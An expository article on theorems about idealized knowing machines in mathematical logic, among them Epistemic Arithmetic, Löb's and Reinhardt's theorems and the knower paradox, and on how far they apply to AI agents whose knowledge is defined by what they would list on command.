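# Theorems about knowing machines and what they show about the knowledge of AI agents

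## What logicians mean by a knowing machine

In mathematical logic, a knowing machine is an idealized knower whose knowledge is a set of sentences in a fixed formal language, and some computer program, given unlimited time, could list exactly those sentences. Since the 1980s, logicians have proved theorems about what such a machine can know about itself and others like it, including whether it can know its own program or know that it is never wrong. Alexander (2013), in *Fast-collapsing theories*, calls the subjects of these theorems "idealized truthful mechanical knowing agents" and cites as well known the result that no such agent can know both its own truthfulness and its own code.

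AI agents are machines, and people readily say that they know things. A theorem about knowing machines applies to an AI agent exactly when the agent satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. A *bridging assumption* is a claim about a real agent that must be true for such a theorem to apply to it.

A theorem can be relied on in a particular case only if its conditions hold there. Someone buying tiles for a room might measure two adjoining walls at four metres and three, multiply, and order twelve square metres. This calculation uses a theorem about rectangles, so it assumes that the room is a rectangle. In an old house it may not be, and then the order can be wrong even though the theorem is true. For knowing machines, the conditions include whether the agent draws every logical consequence of what it knows and whether it ever makes a mistake. Stating them exactly takes a formal language, which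 logicians build on top of arithmetic.

### Arithmetic, programs and the sets they list

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard axiom system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero, a symbol S for "the next number after", signs for addition and multiplication, and the usual logical vocabulary. The number 3 is written S(S(S(0))). Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Another family of axioms expresses induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next, then every number has it. A proof is a finite chain of steps from the axioms. The proof of 1 + 1 = 2 starts with S(0) + S(0). The second of the two axioms above turns this into S(S(0) + 0), and the first turns that into S(S(0)), which is 2. Logicians say that PA proves a sentence when such a chain leads to it.

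A program is a finite text, so we can arrange all programs in a single numbered list. A program's number in the list, e, is its code, or index, and W_e is the set of numbers that program e prints if left to run forever. If program 5012 prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, then W_5012 is the set of even numbers. A program that prints the same numbers in another order has a different code but produces the same set.

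Logicians also assign each sentence φ a number, called its Gödel number and written ⌜φ⌝, so a list of numbers can serve as a list of sentences. Alexander points out in *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* that the language of PA can express "x is in W_e". An arithmetical sentence can therefore be about what a program lists, and a machine that knows arithmetical sentences can know things about programs, possibly including the one that generates its own knowledge.

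A set is computably enumerable if some program lists its members. For example, a program can list every sentence that PA proves by going through all finite texts in order, checking which are correct proofs from the axioms of PA, and printing the last line of each. But no program can decide, for an arbitrary sentence, whether it will eventually appear on the list. If the axioms of PA are true, a program stops exactly when PA proves that it stops. A program that could decide what appears on the list could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which Turing showed no program can solve. The knowledge of a knowing machine is computably enumerable, but the definition does not require that a program be able to decide whether the machine knows a given sentence.

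### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel proved his incompleteness theorems in 1931. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. By the first theorem, every consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has a sentence that it neither proves nor disproves. *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this version, which includes a refinement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936. The proof supplies a mechanical way to find the sentence from a specification of the system. Either the sentence or its negation is true, so there is a truth that the system does not prove.

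The second theorem shows that a consistent system of this sort cannot prove one particular truth, its own consistency. For PA, this truth is expressed by the sentence Con(PA), which states that no proof from the axioms of PA ends in 0 = 1. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains which kinds of true sentences PA can always prove and where it first fails. PA proves every true sentence stating that some number passes a given mechanical test, because one can exhibit the number and run the test. Con(PA) instead states that every number *fails* a test, that of coding a proof of 0 = 1. No finite amount of testing can establish a claim about every number, and sentences of this form are the simplest kind that can be true but unprovable in PA.

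Both theorems are about provability in a particular system. A stronger system, second-order arithmetic, proves Con(PA). It cannot prove its own consistency, but third-order arithmetic can prove it, and each higher order can prove the consistency of the one below. So Gödel did not think the sentences he had found were beyond all proof. John Lucas and Roger Penrose later argued from his theorems that the human mind surpasses every machine, but, as Koellner objects, their argument covers only systems that the mind can know to be correct.

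### Epistemic Arithmetic

Stewart Shapiro, a philosopher of mathematics, set out Epistemic Arithmetic in a chapter of *Intensional Mathematics* (1985). It adds to the language of PA an operator K, which attaches to a formula as "not" does. Shapiro wanted to combine classical and intuitionistic arithmetic in one system, a purpose that had little to do with machines. In intuitionistic arithmetic, anyone who asserts that a number with some property exists is claiming a way of finding one, whereas classical arithmetic allows the assertion on indirect grounds. K makes it possible to express this difference, since ∃xA(x) means that some number has property A, while ∃xK(A(x)) means that there is a particular number of which one can know that it has property A. Horsten (1998), in *In Defense of Epistemic Arithmetic*, reports that Shapiro read K as "it is ideally, or potentially, knowable that".

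Logicians who study knowing machines use the same language but interpret K differently. They read K(1 + 1 = 2) as "I, the agent, know that 1 + 1 = 2", where the agent may be a machine. The language can then express ignorance as well as knowledge. For example, let φ(x) mean "program x eventually stops". The sentence ∃x(¬K(φ(x)) ∧ ¬K(¬φ(x))) is true if, for some program, the agent knows neither that it stops nor that it runs for ever.

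Four axioms usually govern K. In each, φ and ψ stand for any sentences of the language, including sentences that contain K.

| Axiom | Formula | In English |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | K(φ), whenever φ is logically valid | The agent knows every truth of pure logic. |
| E2 | K(φ → ψ) → (K(φ) → K(ψ)) | If the agent knows that φ implies ψ, and knows φ, it knows ψ. |
| E3 | K(φ) → φ | What the agent knows is true. |
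| E4 | K(φ) → K(K(φ)) | If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. |

Together, E1 and E2 imply that the agent knows whatever follows logically from what it knows, however long the derivation. Logicians call this property closure. Suppose φ follows from a hundred sentences that the agent knows. The long conditional from those sentences to φ is then logically valid, so the agent knows it by E1. Applying E2 a hundred times, once for each premise, shows that the agent knows φ.

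"Logically valid" has a narrow meaning here. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) uses a logic that treats a formula beginning with K almost as an unanalysed unit. K(φ) → φ is therefore not logically valid, and E1 does not put it among the things the agent knows. The axioms of PA are not logically valid either. So besides E1 to E4, full Epistemic Arithmetic includes the statements that the agent *knows* every instance of E1 to E4 and every axiom of PA. Induction also extends to formulas that contain K. If the agent knows that 0 has a property, and whenever it knows that a number has the property it also knows that the next number does, then for every number, the agent knows that the number has the property. The agent can also carry out this reasoning about itself.

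### Truthfulness, known truthfulness and consistency

A multiplication table without misprints is truthful because every line in it is correct, but no line states that the table has no misprints. An agent can likewise be truthful without knowing that it is. It is truthful when K(φ) → φ holds for every φ, meaning that everything it knows is true. It knows its own truthfulness when K(K(φ) → φ) also holds for every φ, meaning that it knows every sentence of the form "if I know φ, then φ".

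One common way of setting up the axioms assumes that the agent knows its own truthfulness, though anyone who adopts it may have meant to assume only that the agent is truthful. Shapiro's version, as Horsten presents it, has K(A) → A as an axiom and a rule for inferring K(A) from A. Applying the rule to the axiom gives K(K(A) → A). Alexander separates the two assumptions with a weaker system, "epistemic arithmetic mod factivity" (factivity is the logicians' word for truthfulness), which keeps E3 as a truth about the agent but not as something the agent knows.

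An agent can also endorse itself without being truthful. Suppose a machine satisfies E1 and E2 and knows the axioms of PA, but its list also contains 0 = 1. This contradicts the axioms, and everything follows from a contradiction, so the machine lists every sentence. These include every sentence of the form "if I know φ, then φ", by which the machine endorses itself, and every false sentence of arithmetic.

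Consistency is a weaker property than truthfulness. For example, if we add to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the resulting system is still consistent. A contradiction in it would give a proof of Con(PA) from PA, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. A machine that listed the consequences of this system would never contradict itself, but it would assert a falsehood.

An agent that knows its own truthfulness knows, in one sense, that it is consistent. It knows the instance K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and it knows from arithmetic that 0 is not 1, so by closure it knows ¬K(0 = 1), "I do not know that 0 = 1". This is compatible with Gödel's second theorem, which concerns an arithmetical sentence about a specified system or program: program e never lists 0 = 1, or in symbols, ⌜0 = 1⌝ is not in W_e. The sentence ¬K(0 = 1) mentions no program. To derive the arithmetical sentence from it, the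 agent needs to know that the sentences it knows are exactly those in W_e. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, writes this condition as K(K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e) for every φ, and defines an agent as knowing its own code when the condition holds. An agent without this knowledge may be sure of its own consistency but unable to derive a theorem about the program that it actually is.

### Why provability obeys other laws

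Gödel met the difference between knowledge and provability in 1933, in a short paper that interpreted intuitionistic logic with the help of an operator for "provable". His axioms for the operator were in essence E2, E3 and E4, together with the rule that whatever one has derived is provable. (Logicians now call this system S4.) The obvious reading of the operator was "provable in the formal system T", for some definite T, and Gödel saw that it fails. Artemov (2007), in *On Two Models of Provability*, lays out the reason. Write □φ for "φ has a proof in T":

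1. The axiom corresponding to E3 gives □φ → φ for every φ.
2. The rule then gives □(□φ → φ).
3. Put 0 = 1 for φ. The result is that T proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
4. Since T also proves that 0 is not 1, this comes to T's proving that T does not prove 0 = 1.

The last line is a proof in T of T's own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent T with enough arithmetic. Gödel's operator therefore had to mean something wider than provability in T. *Intuitionistic Logic versus Classical Logic* (Makarenko, 2019) summarizes Gödel's note on this point, in which the operator means "provable by any correct means" rather than provable in a particular system.

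Most of the laws of provability in PA match those of K. If PA proves φ → ψ and proves φ, it proves ψ; if it proves φ, it proves that it proves φ. The two differ on E3. Every sentence that PA proves is true, but PA proves the conditional "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. This is Löb's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a surprising answer to Leon Henkin's 1952 question. In the logic of provability, called GL after Gödel and Löb, the formal version of the theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, replaces □φ → φ.

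No consistent system can keep both principles along with the rule. The first principle gives □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and the rule then gives □(□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1). From this, Löb's principle gives □(0 = 1), and the first principle then gives 0 = 1. Choosing between the two principles amounts to deciding whether the operator stands for knowledge or for proof in a fixed system.

Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL contains exactly those general principles, expressible with □ and the connectives of propositional logic, that PA can prove about its own provability. He also showed that the principles that are *true* of provability in PA form a larger system, which adds □φ → φ to GL and, as Artemov describes it, drops the rule that whatever one has derived is provable. So for PA the counterpart of E3 is true but not provable in PA. A knowing machine is in much the same position in Alexander's weaker system,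 since it is truthful but does not know that it is.

K also differs from provability in that it applies directly to a sentence φ. "Provable in PA" is a predicate of numbers that applies to ⌜φ⌝, the code of φ, and one can use it to speak of all sentences at once. Koellner explains that logicians have little choice but to treat K differently, since Gödel, Myhill, Montague and Thomason showed that under fairly general conditions a theory of this kind with K as a predicate is inconsistent. As a result, Epistemic Arithmetic has no single sentence for "everything I know is true". It has only the separate sentences K(φ) → φ, one for each φ, so knowing one's own truthfulness means knowing every one of them.

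### What the idealization leaves out

A knowing machine never runs out of time or memory. Alexander imagines an agent that, when asked, recites prime numbers forever without getting bored or making mistakes. He compares it to the frictionless plane of elementary physics and the endless tape of a Turing machine. E1 alone requires more than any physical machine could do because, as Koellner observes, most truths of logic are too long for any actual agent to comprehend, and most have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. E3 rules out error. The machine also makes no new observations. A real agent learns things and revises its views, so Alexander fixes the agent's knowledge at an instant and supposes that it then works undisturbed.

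Logicians accept all this for more than one reason. Alexander reasons as a physicist would, that one understands the simple case first and then moves towards realistic ones. Koellner is answering opponents who hold that an ideal human mind outstrips every machine. He grants that mind the most generous powers he can, because if their argument fails even then, it fails altogether. He is openly sceptical of the terms of the debate. Horsten thinks that formalizing a word need not preserve its everyday meaning. Set theorists, for example, treat a function as a set of ordered pairs, which is hardly what anyone meant by "function" beforehand, but the definition is excellent because of what it lets them prove.

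None of these reasons gives reason to think that E1 to E4 hold of a particular agent. Koellner's generous assumptions about K make the negative result more impressive in his dispute, but they make such results harder to apply to an AI system. A stronger K means more axioms that a real agent may fail to satisfy, and an impossibility proof that relies on closure does not apply to an agent that does not know all the consequences of what it knows.

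## Defining an AI's knowledge by what it would list on command

Before asking whether an AI system satisfies E1 to E4, one has to define K for that system, so that "the AI knows φ" is either true or false for each sentence φ of Epistemic Arithmetic (EA). Philosophers have disagreed about the meaning of "know" since Plato, and Alexander ran into this problem when he told AI researchers that an idealized machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. They asked what it would mean for an AI to know anything at all. In 2020 he proposed a definition that covers only EA-sentences. An AI knows such a sentence if and only if it would eventually list the sentence after receiving the command "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know."

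The definition concerns what the AI would list if it received the command at a given instant and no further input after that, even if nobody ever issues the command. Alexander considers it an advantage that the definition depends only on the AI's output. If engineers discovered that one AI keeps its knowledge in "Memory Bank 35" and defined knowledge as the contents of that bank, their definition would be useless for an AI without such a bank.

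### The charge of circularity

Alexander argues that his definition is not circular, even though the word "know" appears both in what he is defining and in the command. The AI's response depends on how the AI understands the word, and nothing a philosopher later decides about "knowledge" can change that response. To make this plainer, he relabels the definition so that an AI "groks" φ if it would list φ on receiving the same command. The definition is otherwise the same, and it is not circular because "grok" does not occur in the command.

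As another example, some pocket calculators display 1 for 0⁰ and others display an error message. One can define "the 0⁰ of a calculator" as whatever it displays when someone enters 0⁰. The manufacturer programmed that answer beforehand, and the calculator has no access to the definition.

The reply works only if the AI is separate from whoever applies the definition. An AI could apply the definition to machines it had built, as Alexander notes, but not to itself, because its output would then depend on the definition and the definition would be circular. The definition also depends on whatever the AI means by "know", which may not be what anyone else means.

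### What the assumptions about the AI are for

Alexander writes about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad competence rather than skill at one task. He makes assumptions about how such an AI behaves instead of formally defining the term.

| Assumption | What it means | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A Turing machine could compute the AI's output from its input so far. | The AI's knowledge is computably enumerable. |
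| Obedient | The AI carries out commands as given. | The definition agrees with the AI's own notion of knowledge. |
| Tireless | The AI continues a tedious task forever, without slips. | The list can be infinite. |
| Fluent in English | The AI handles words like "know" as easily as a casual speaker does. | The command means something to the AI before anyone defines anything. |

Determinism makes the AI's knowledge enumerable. Suppose we copy the AI's program and its stored state at the instant in question. A second program gives the copy the command, sends it nothing more, and prints each EA-sentence that the copy produces. This second program lists exactly the sentences the AI knows, so its code is a number e for which W_e is the AI's knowledge. An AI that meets this assumption is therefore a knowing machine in the sense of the previous section, even if it is not clever or honest. In theorems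 about such machines, "its own code" refers to the code of a program that lists the AI's knowledge, and that program includes the stored state and the command as well as the software.

Under this definition, an AI knows φ exactly when it would list φ on command. An obedient AI would list φ exactly when it knows φ in its own sense of the word. So for an obedient AI, the two notions of knowledge cover the same sentences, whatever goes on inside it.

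If we assume that a deterministic AI would obey the command to list everything it knows, we also assume that some program can list exactly what the AI counts as knowledge. An AI that used "know" for every true sentence of arithmetic could not obey, because no program lists exactly those sentences.

### Why asking about one sentence at a time fails

Under a simpler definition, an AI knows φ if it answers yes to the question "Do you know φ? (Yes or no)". Alexander calls this quick-knowing and proves that it cannot serve as a notion of ideal knowledge.

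The set of sentences the AI says yes to is computable, meaning that a program can decide whether any given sentence belongs to it. The program asks a copy of the AI and waits for the answer, which an obedient AI always gives. Suppose that the AI never says yes to a falsehood. By Alexander's theorem, it must then either fail to say yes to some axiom of PA, or say yes to two sentences ψ and ψ → φ without saying yes to φ.

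1. Suppose the AI said yes to everything that PA proves. Take any program p and ask the AI whether it knows that p eventually stops. If p does stop, PA proves this, so the AI answers yes. If p never stops, "p stops" is false, so the AI does not answer yes. Asking such questions would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.
2. So PA proves some sentence to which the AI does not say yes. Among all such sentences, let φ be one with the shortest possible proof, counted in lines.
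3. One can set up PA so that the laws of logic are among its axioms and every other line of a proof follows from two earlier lines, one of the form ψ and the other stating that ψ implies the new line. If φ is an axiom, the AI has missed an axiom.
4. If φ is not an axiom, it follows from two earlier lines ψ and ψ → φ. Each of these has a shorter proof than φ, so the AI says yes to both. It does not say yes to φ, and closure fails.

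Listing avoids the problem because the observer may have to wait. If φ has not appeared after a million years, it may still appear later, so the list does not give a way to decide which programs stop. For the same reason, watching the list cannot by itself show that the AI does not know a sentence.

The proof relies on the AI answering every question in a finite time. If the AI had no time limit and could stay silent forever about sentences it did not know, the yes-set would be computably enumerable but perhaps not computable, and the argument in step 1 would no longer work. This version of questioning amounts to the listing definition, with one list spread over many conversations.

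Halpern and Pucella's *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (2005) keeps the time limit and gives up closure. It equips an agent with an algorithm that halts on every question with "Yes", "No" or "?", and counts the agent as explicitly knowing whatever gets a "Yes". Such an agent can know φ and φ → ψ without knowing ψ. Halpern and Pucella want this because they are modelling agents with limited computing power, such as an eavesdropper who cannot factor the large numbers that protect a coded message. Their account is closer to an AI whose answers are needed soon, but most theorems about knowing machines rely on closure and so do not cover the agent they describe. Alexander gives up the time limit instead, because he thinks an AI "should certainly" know the axioms of PA and take the single step from ψ and ψ → φ to φ.

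### The axioms as claims about output

With the listing definition in place, each of the four axioms becomes a claim about what the AI would do.

| Axiom | What the AI would do on receiving the command |
|---|---|
| E1 | It would list every logically valid EA-sentence. |
| E2 | If it would list φ → ψ and would also list φ, it would list ψ. |
| E3 | It would list only true sentences. |
| E4 | If it would list φ, it would also list K(φ). |

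Alexander uses these conditions to sort AIs, for example into those that satisfy E3 and those that fail it. He does not claim that every AI satisfies them. People who disagree about the nature of knowledge can still agree on whether a certain machine would ever list 0 = 1.

The sentence K(1 + 1 = 2) is true exactly when the AI would list 1 + 1 = 2. So K(φ) is a claim about the AI's own output, and ¬K(φ) means that the AI would never list φ. E3 requires every such claim the AI lists to be correct. An AI that listed ¬K(φ) in its first hour and φ a century later would fail E3, even if φ were a true sentence of arithmetic.

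Alexander extends the definition to formulas with variables by replacing the variables with numerals. For example, "the AI knows that program x stops" is true of the number 3 when the AI would list "program 3 stops". The previous section's example of a sentence expressing ignorance is then true of an AI when, for some number n, the AI would list neither "program n stops" nor "program n never stops".

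We can prove that every deterministic AI satisfying E3 has such a number. Suppose that, for every n, one of the two sentences would eventually appear. To find out whether program n stops, we could run a copy of the AI until one of them did. The AI lists only truths, so the answer would be right and we would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument uses only determinism and truthfulness, so it holds even if the AI fails E1, E2 and E4.

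### Which results carry over

Alexander gives a rule for applying theorems from logic to AI. Presumably every suitably idealized AI is a knowing machine, but many knowing machines are not AIs. So if no knowing machine can have some property, no suitably idealized AI can have it either. If some knowing machine does have the property, that is only evidence that an AI could have it too, because the machine may not be an AI.

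Alexander's own examples come from work that William Reinhardt began in the 1980s. Timothy Carlson proved that a knowing machine can know that it is a machine, which Alexander takes as evidence that an AI can know this about itself. Reinhardt proved that a machine cannot know which machine it is, and Alexander applies this result directly to AI.

When the rule is applied to impossibility results, "suitably idealized" means that the AI's list satisfies the axioms of the theorem in question. The theorem about programs that stop covers many possible AIs. Reinhardt's covers far fewer because, among other things, it requires the AI to know its own truthfulness, so the list must contain K(φ) → φ for every φ. If a machine knows that it is truthful, the claim that it also knows its own code leads to a contradiction. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) shows that the contradiction disappears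 if the machine is truthful but need not know that it is, and constructs such a machine that knows its own code.

An AI could therefore satisfy all of E1 to E4 and still not be covered by Reinhardt's theorem. Alexander acknowledges this in a footnote to his example, where he amends "its own code" to "its own code and its own truthfulness". The rule for impossibility results is sound once it includes the axioms, and it can then also be used in reverse. If engineers established that an AI would list a statement that correctly identifies the program generating its knowledge, they could conclude that the AI fails at least one of the conditions of Reinhardt's theorem, without knowing which.

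Possibility results are less simple, because the listing definition seems to make them easy to carry over to AI agents. Suppose a capable AI is given a program that a logician constructed in a possibility proof, and runs it whenever it receives Alexander's command. Going by output alone, the AI now knows exactly what the program lists, including the sentences containing K, since K(φ) is true whenever φ is on the list.

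An obedient AI could not use the trick of reciting a list that someone had given it, because the command was to list what it knows in its own sense of "knows". A possibility proof therefore leaves open whether an AI could arrive at those sentences as its own knowledge while also doing everything else that makes it an AI. The proof does show that the axioms are consistent with this, which removes one reason for thinking it impossible. That seems to be evidence that such an AI is possible, but fairly weak evidence, because the only known example is a machine that someone built for a proof.

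### Objections to the hypothetical command

No one will give an AI this command and wait forever, so the definition relies on what the AI *would* list. Many ordinary properties also depend on what would happen. For example, sugar in a sealed jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water. A deterministic machine is an especially easy case, since its program and stored state determine everything it would output.

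The AI goes on thinking after it receives the command, so the definition counts a sentence that it would first prove in a thousand years as something it knows now. This is harder to defend, since few people would say that they already know a theorem they will prove next year. Alexander assumes that the AI uses "know" much as a casual speaker does, but a casual speaker told to list everything they know might recite what they had already learned and then stop. The list may then be finite and fail E1. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander 2019) has an earlier version of the command that handles this better. It tells the agents to utter, until further notice, "all the facts that you can think of" and know to be true, which makes clear that they should keep thinking. K then means something like "could come to know by thought alone", which is the meaning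 that closure requires.

An AI might also be insincere. In the 2019 paper, Alexander imagines an agent that utters 1 = 0 out of spite at losing its senses, one that falls silent, and one that demands its sensors back. He also imagines a well-meaning agent that trusts a badly behaved one and repeats its error. He says there is little one can say about badly behaved agents and excludes them. But enumerability depends only on determinism, so even a lying AI produces a list that some program can generate, and any theorem whose axioms hold of that list applies to that list. The theorem is then about what the AI professes to know, and the AI may know much that it does not disclose.

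An AI can also leave something it knows off the list without intending to hide it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found questions for which a classifier trained on a language model's internal states ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Defining knowledge by such rankings would cover these cases, but it would require training a classifier for each model, which is close to defining knowledge by Memory Bank 35.

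Two commands with the same meaning may produce different lists. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, asked language models to confirm that a user held a stated belief, and found that accuracy depended on the verb that expressed the belief. When the belief was false, adding an instruction not to fact-check it raised average accuracy for four common verbs from 48.3% to 80.7%. Alexander's definition still picks out a single list, because Alexander specifies the exact words of the command. Each rewording defines its own list, and a theorem applies to every list that satisfies its axioms. But if the lists differ, no single list can be called "the AI's knowledge", and anyone who claims that an AI is truthful has to specify the command.

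Language models usually choose each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same command can produce different lists on different occasions. This is a problem for the assumption of determinism. Halpern and Pucella face the same problem with their own algorithms, and they treat the sequence of coin tosses as an extra input, so that the algorithm is deterministic once the tosses are fixed. The same solution works for an AI on an ordinary computer, where a formula generates the "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed. Each seed then gives one computably enumerable list.

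A definition that does not depend on the seed could say that the AI knows φ if the probability that it ever lists φ is more than one half. A program can still list these sentences by simulating the AI on longer and longer sequences of coin tosses, adding up the probabilities of the sequences on which φ has appeared, and printing φ once the total passes one half. But closure can fail. The AI might list φ in 60% of runs and φ → ψ in 60%, with only 20% of runs containing both, and it might list ψ in no others. Requiring probability 1 restores closure, provided each run's list is closed, because two events that each have probability 1 also occur together with probability 1. However, the known sentences may then no longer be computably enumerable, since a finite amount of simulation cannot always establish that a probability is exactly 1. Of these options, only fixing the seed preserves both closure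 and computable enumerability in general.

Fixing the seed may be hard in practice. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeatedly had a commercial model list all the facts it knew about ancient Babylon, one subject at a time, with the randomness setting at zero. On average, two runs shared only about a third of the people, places and other named things that appeared in either. An outside user who cannot control every source of variation cannot make the list come out the same each time, even if the machine is deterministic when fully specified.

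Finally, an AI may misunderstand the word "know". Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) reported in *Belief in the Machine* that the language models they tested did not firmly grasp that one can know only what is true. An AI that took "know" to mean "feel sure of" could obey the command perfectly and still list falsehoods. Alexander's definition still covers such an AI, but the AI fails E3, and theorems that assume truthfulness do not apply to it.

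A confused AI might also use "know" in one sense when it obeys the command and interpret the symbol K in another. It might list ¬K(φ) because it is not *certain* of φ, and then list φ because it is fairly sure. The 2019 command improves on this too, by defining each knowledge operator as the set of facts that the agent it refers to would utter on receiving that same command in isolation. The meaning of K then no longer depends on how well the AI understands "know", and the AI needs the English word only to decide which facts to list.

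## A machine that knows it is truthful cannot know its own program

William Reinhardt's theorem of 1985 carries Gödel's first incompleteness theorem over from proof to knowledge. Gödel's theorem concerns one formal system at a time, and a stronger system may prove what a weaker one misses. Reinhardt's theorem is "absolute" in that it concerns everything a machine knows, however the machine came to know it. It refutes a claim that a machine might make about itself, which Timothy Carlson put into English as "I am a Turing machine, and I know which one". (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program.)

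### The proof

In symbols, the claim is that the following holds for every formula φ(x) whose only variable is x:

∃e K(∀x(K(φ(x)) ↔ x ∈ W_e))

This means that, for some particular program e, the machine knows that e prints exactly the numbers x for which the machine knows φ(x). If the K comes before the ∃e instead, as in K(∃e∀x(K(φ(x)) ↔ x ∈ W_e)), the formula means only that the machine knows there is *some* such program, as a detective may know that one of the guests stole the painting without knowing which. Carlson proved that a machine can know both this weaker claim and its own truthfulness.

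Alexander explains why a machine that knows its own code must satisfy the stronger formula. Suppose the machine knows that program m lists exactly the sentences that the machine knows. It can then write a second program that runs m and prints n whenever m lists a sentence of the form "program n runs forever". The machine knows what the second program prints because it knows how it wrote that program. The same construction works for any formula φ in place of "program n runs forever".

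One φ is enough to refute the claim. Let φ(x) be "x ∉ W_x", which means that program x never prints its own code. Program 5012 in the earlier example prints the even numbers, so it prints its own code. If program 5014 prints the odd numbers, it never prints its own code.

Suppose that a machine is truthful and knows that it is. Suppose it also knows that program e prints exactly the codes x for which the machine knows "x ∉ W_x". If program e printed e, the machine would know that e never prints e, and this would be true, because the machine knows only truths. So program e never prints e. This follows from what program e prints and from the machine's truthfulness. The machine knows both, so it can also deduce that program e never prints e. But program e prints every code for which the machine knows this, so it does print e, and the machine knows something false.

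The table sets out the same argument with the axioms marked. N stands for the sentence "e ∉ W_e".

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(K(N) ↔ e ∈ W_e) | The machine knows what program e prints, and puts e for x (E1, E2). |
| 2 | K(K(N) → N) | The machine knows its own truthfulness. |
| 3 | K(N) | N follows by logic from the two sentences that the machine knows in lines 1 and 2 (E1, E2). |
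| 4 | K(N) ↔ e ∈ W_e | What the machine knows in line 1 is true (E3). |
| 5 | e ∈ W_e | This follows from lines 3 and 4. |
| 6 | e ∉ W_e | The machine knows N by line 3, so N is true (E3). |

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so no machine satisfies all the assumptions.

### How little the proof assumes

The proof does not use E4 or any axiom of PA. It needs arithmetic only as a language in which the machine can express claims about programs.

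The argument also uses very little of closure. The agent has to put e for x in one sentence and then draw one conclusion that a student could check in a minute. The argument still applies to an agent that misses nearly every other consequence of its knowledge, as long as it can take these two steps. Similarly, the agent needs to know only one instance of K(φ) → φ, the instance K(N) → N in line 2.

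If a truthful machine lacks that instance, or does not know what program e prints, a contradiction need not follow. N is then true, but the machine does not know it.

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* proves the theorem for a machine that knows K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e for every sentence φ, where program e now lists all the machine's knowledge. This version does use PA, because it relies on Gödel's *diagonal lemma*. By the lemma, for any property of numbers that the language can express, PA proves some sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code has that property. The property "not in W_e" gives a sentence G that is true exactly when program e never lists G. The rest of the argument is as before, with G in place of N.

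Lucas, Benacerraf, Reinhardt, Penrose, Carlson and Putnam gave proofs that a machine cannot know its own code. Alexander finds that these proofs all assume, in some form, that the machine knows it is truthful. In *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, one axiom is that the machine knows all the axioms listed above that one, and the axiom that the machine is truthful comes just below it. If we swap the two, the machine also knows that it is truthful, and no machine that satisfies the new list can know its own code.

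### The knower paradox

Kaplan and Montague (1960) derived a similar contradiction in *A paradox regained*, twenty-five years before Reinhardt, without assuming that the knower is a machine. They were working on the puzzle of the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces that an exam will take place on a day the students will not be able to foresee. Their contradiction is now called the knower paradox.

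They treated knowledge as a predicate of sentences, so that K(⌜φ⌝) states that the number ⌜φ⌝ has the property of being the code of something the agent knows. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that arithmetic proves equivalent to K(⌜¬D⌝), "I know that not-D". The contradiction then takes four steps:

1. Suppose D is true. Then the agent knows ¬D, and since the agent knows only truths, ¬D is true. So D cannot be true, and we have proved ¬D.
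2. The proof relied on arithmetic and on one instance of truthfulness, K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D. If the agent knows both of these and can follow the proof, it knows ¬D.
3. So K(⌜¬D⌝) is true, and this is equivalent to D.
4. Both D and ¬D are therefore true.

The argument doesn't assume that a program could list what the agent knows, so it would apply equally to a mathematician with unlimited insight. It again relies little on closure because, as *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox* points out, the agent need only know the conclusion of one particular proof, which we can write out for it.

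*Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes the knower paradox as a generalization of Tarski's theorem that a language containing arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate T for which T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ holds for every φ. For a knowledge predicate K, Kaplan and Montague kept the direction K(⌜φ⌝) → φ. The other direction would make the agent omniscient, so they replaced it with the much weaker requirement that the agent know a few things that follow from what it knows.

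Montague found a still shorter argument in 1963, with necessity in place of knowledge. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives a version for knowledge that makes only two assumptions about K. Whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows whatever the theory proves. Let R be a sentence equivalent to "I do not know R". If the agent knew R, then R would be true and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know R, which is what R states. We have now proved R, so by the second assumption the agent knows R, which is a contradiction. Montague concluded that if necessity is a predicate, "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, is to be sacrificed". (Modal logic is the logic of expressions such as "necessarily" and "the agent knows that".)

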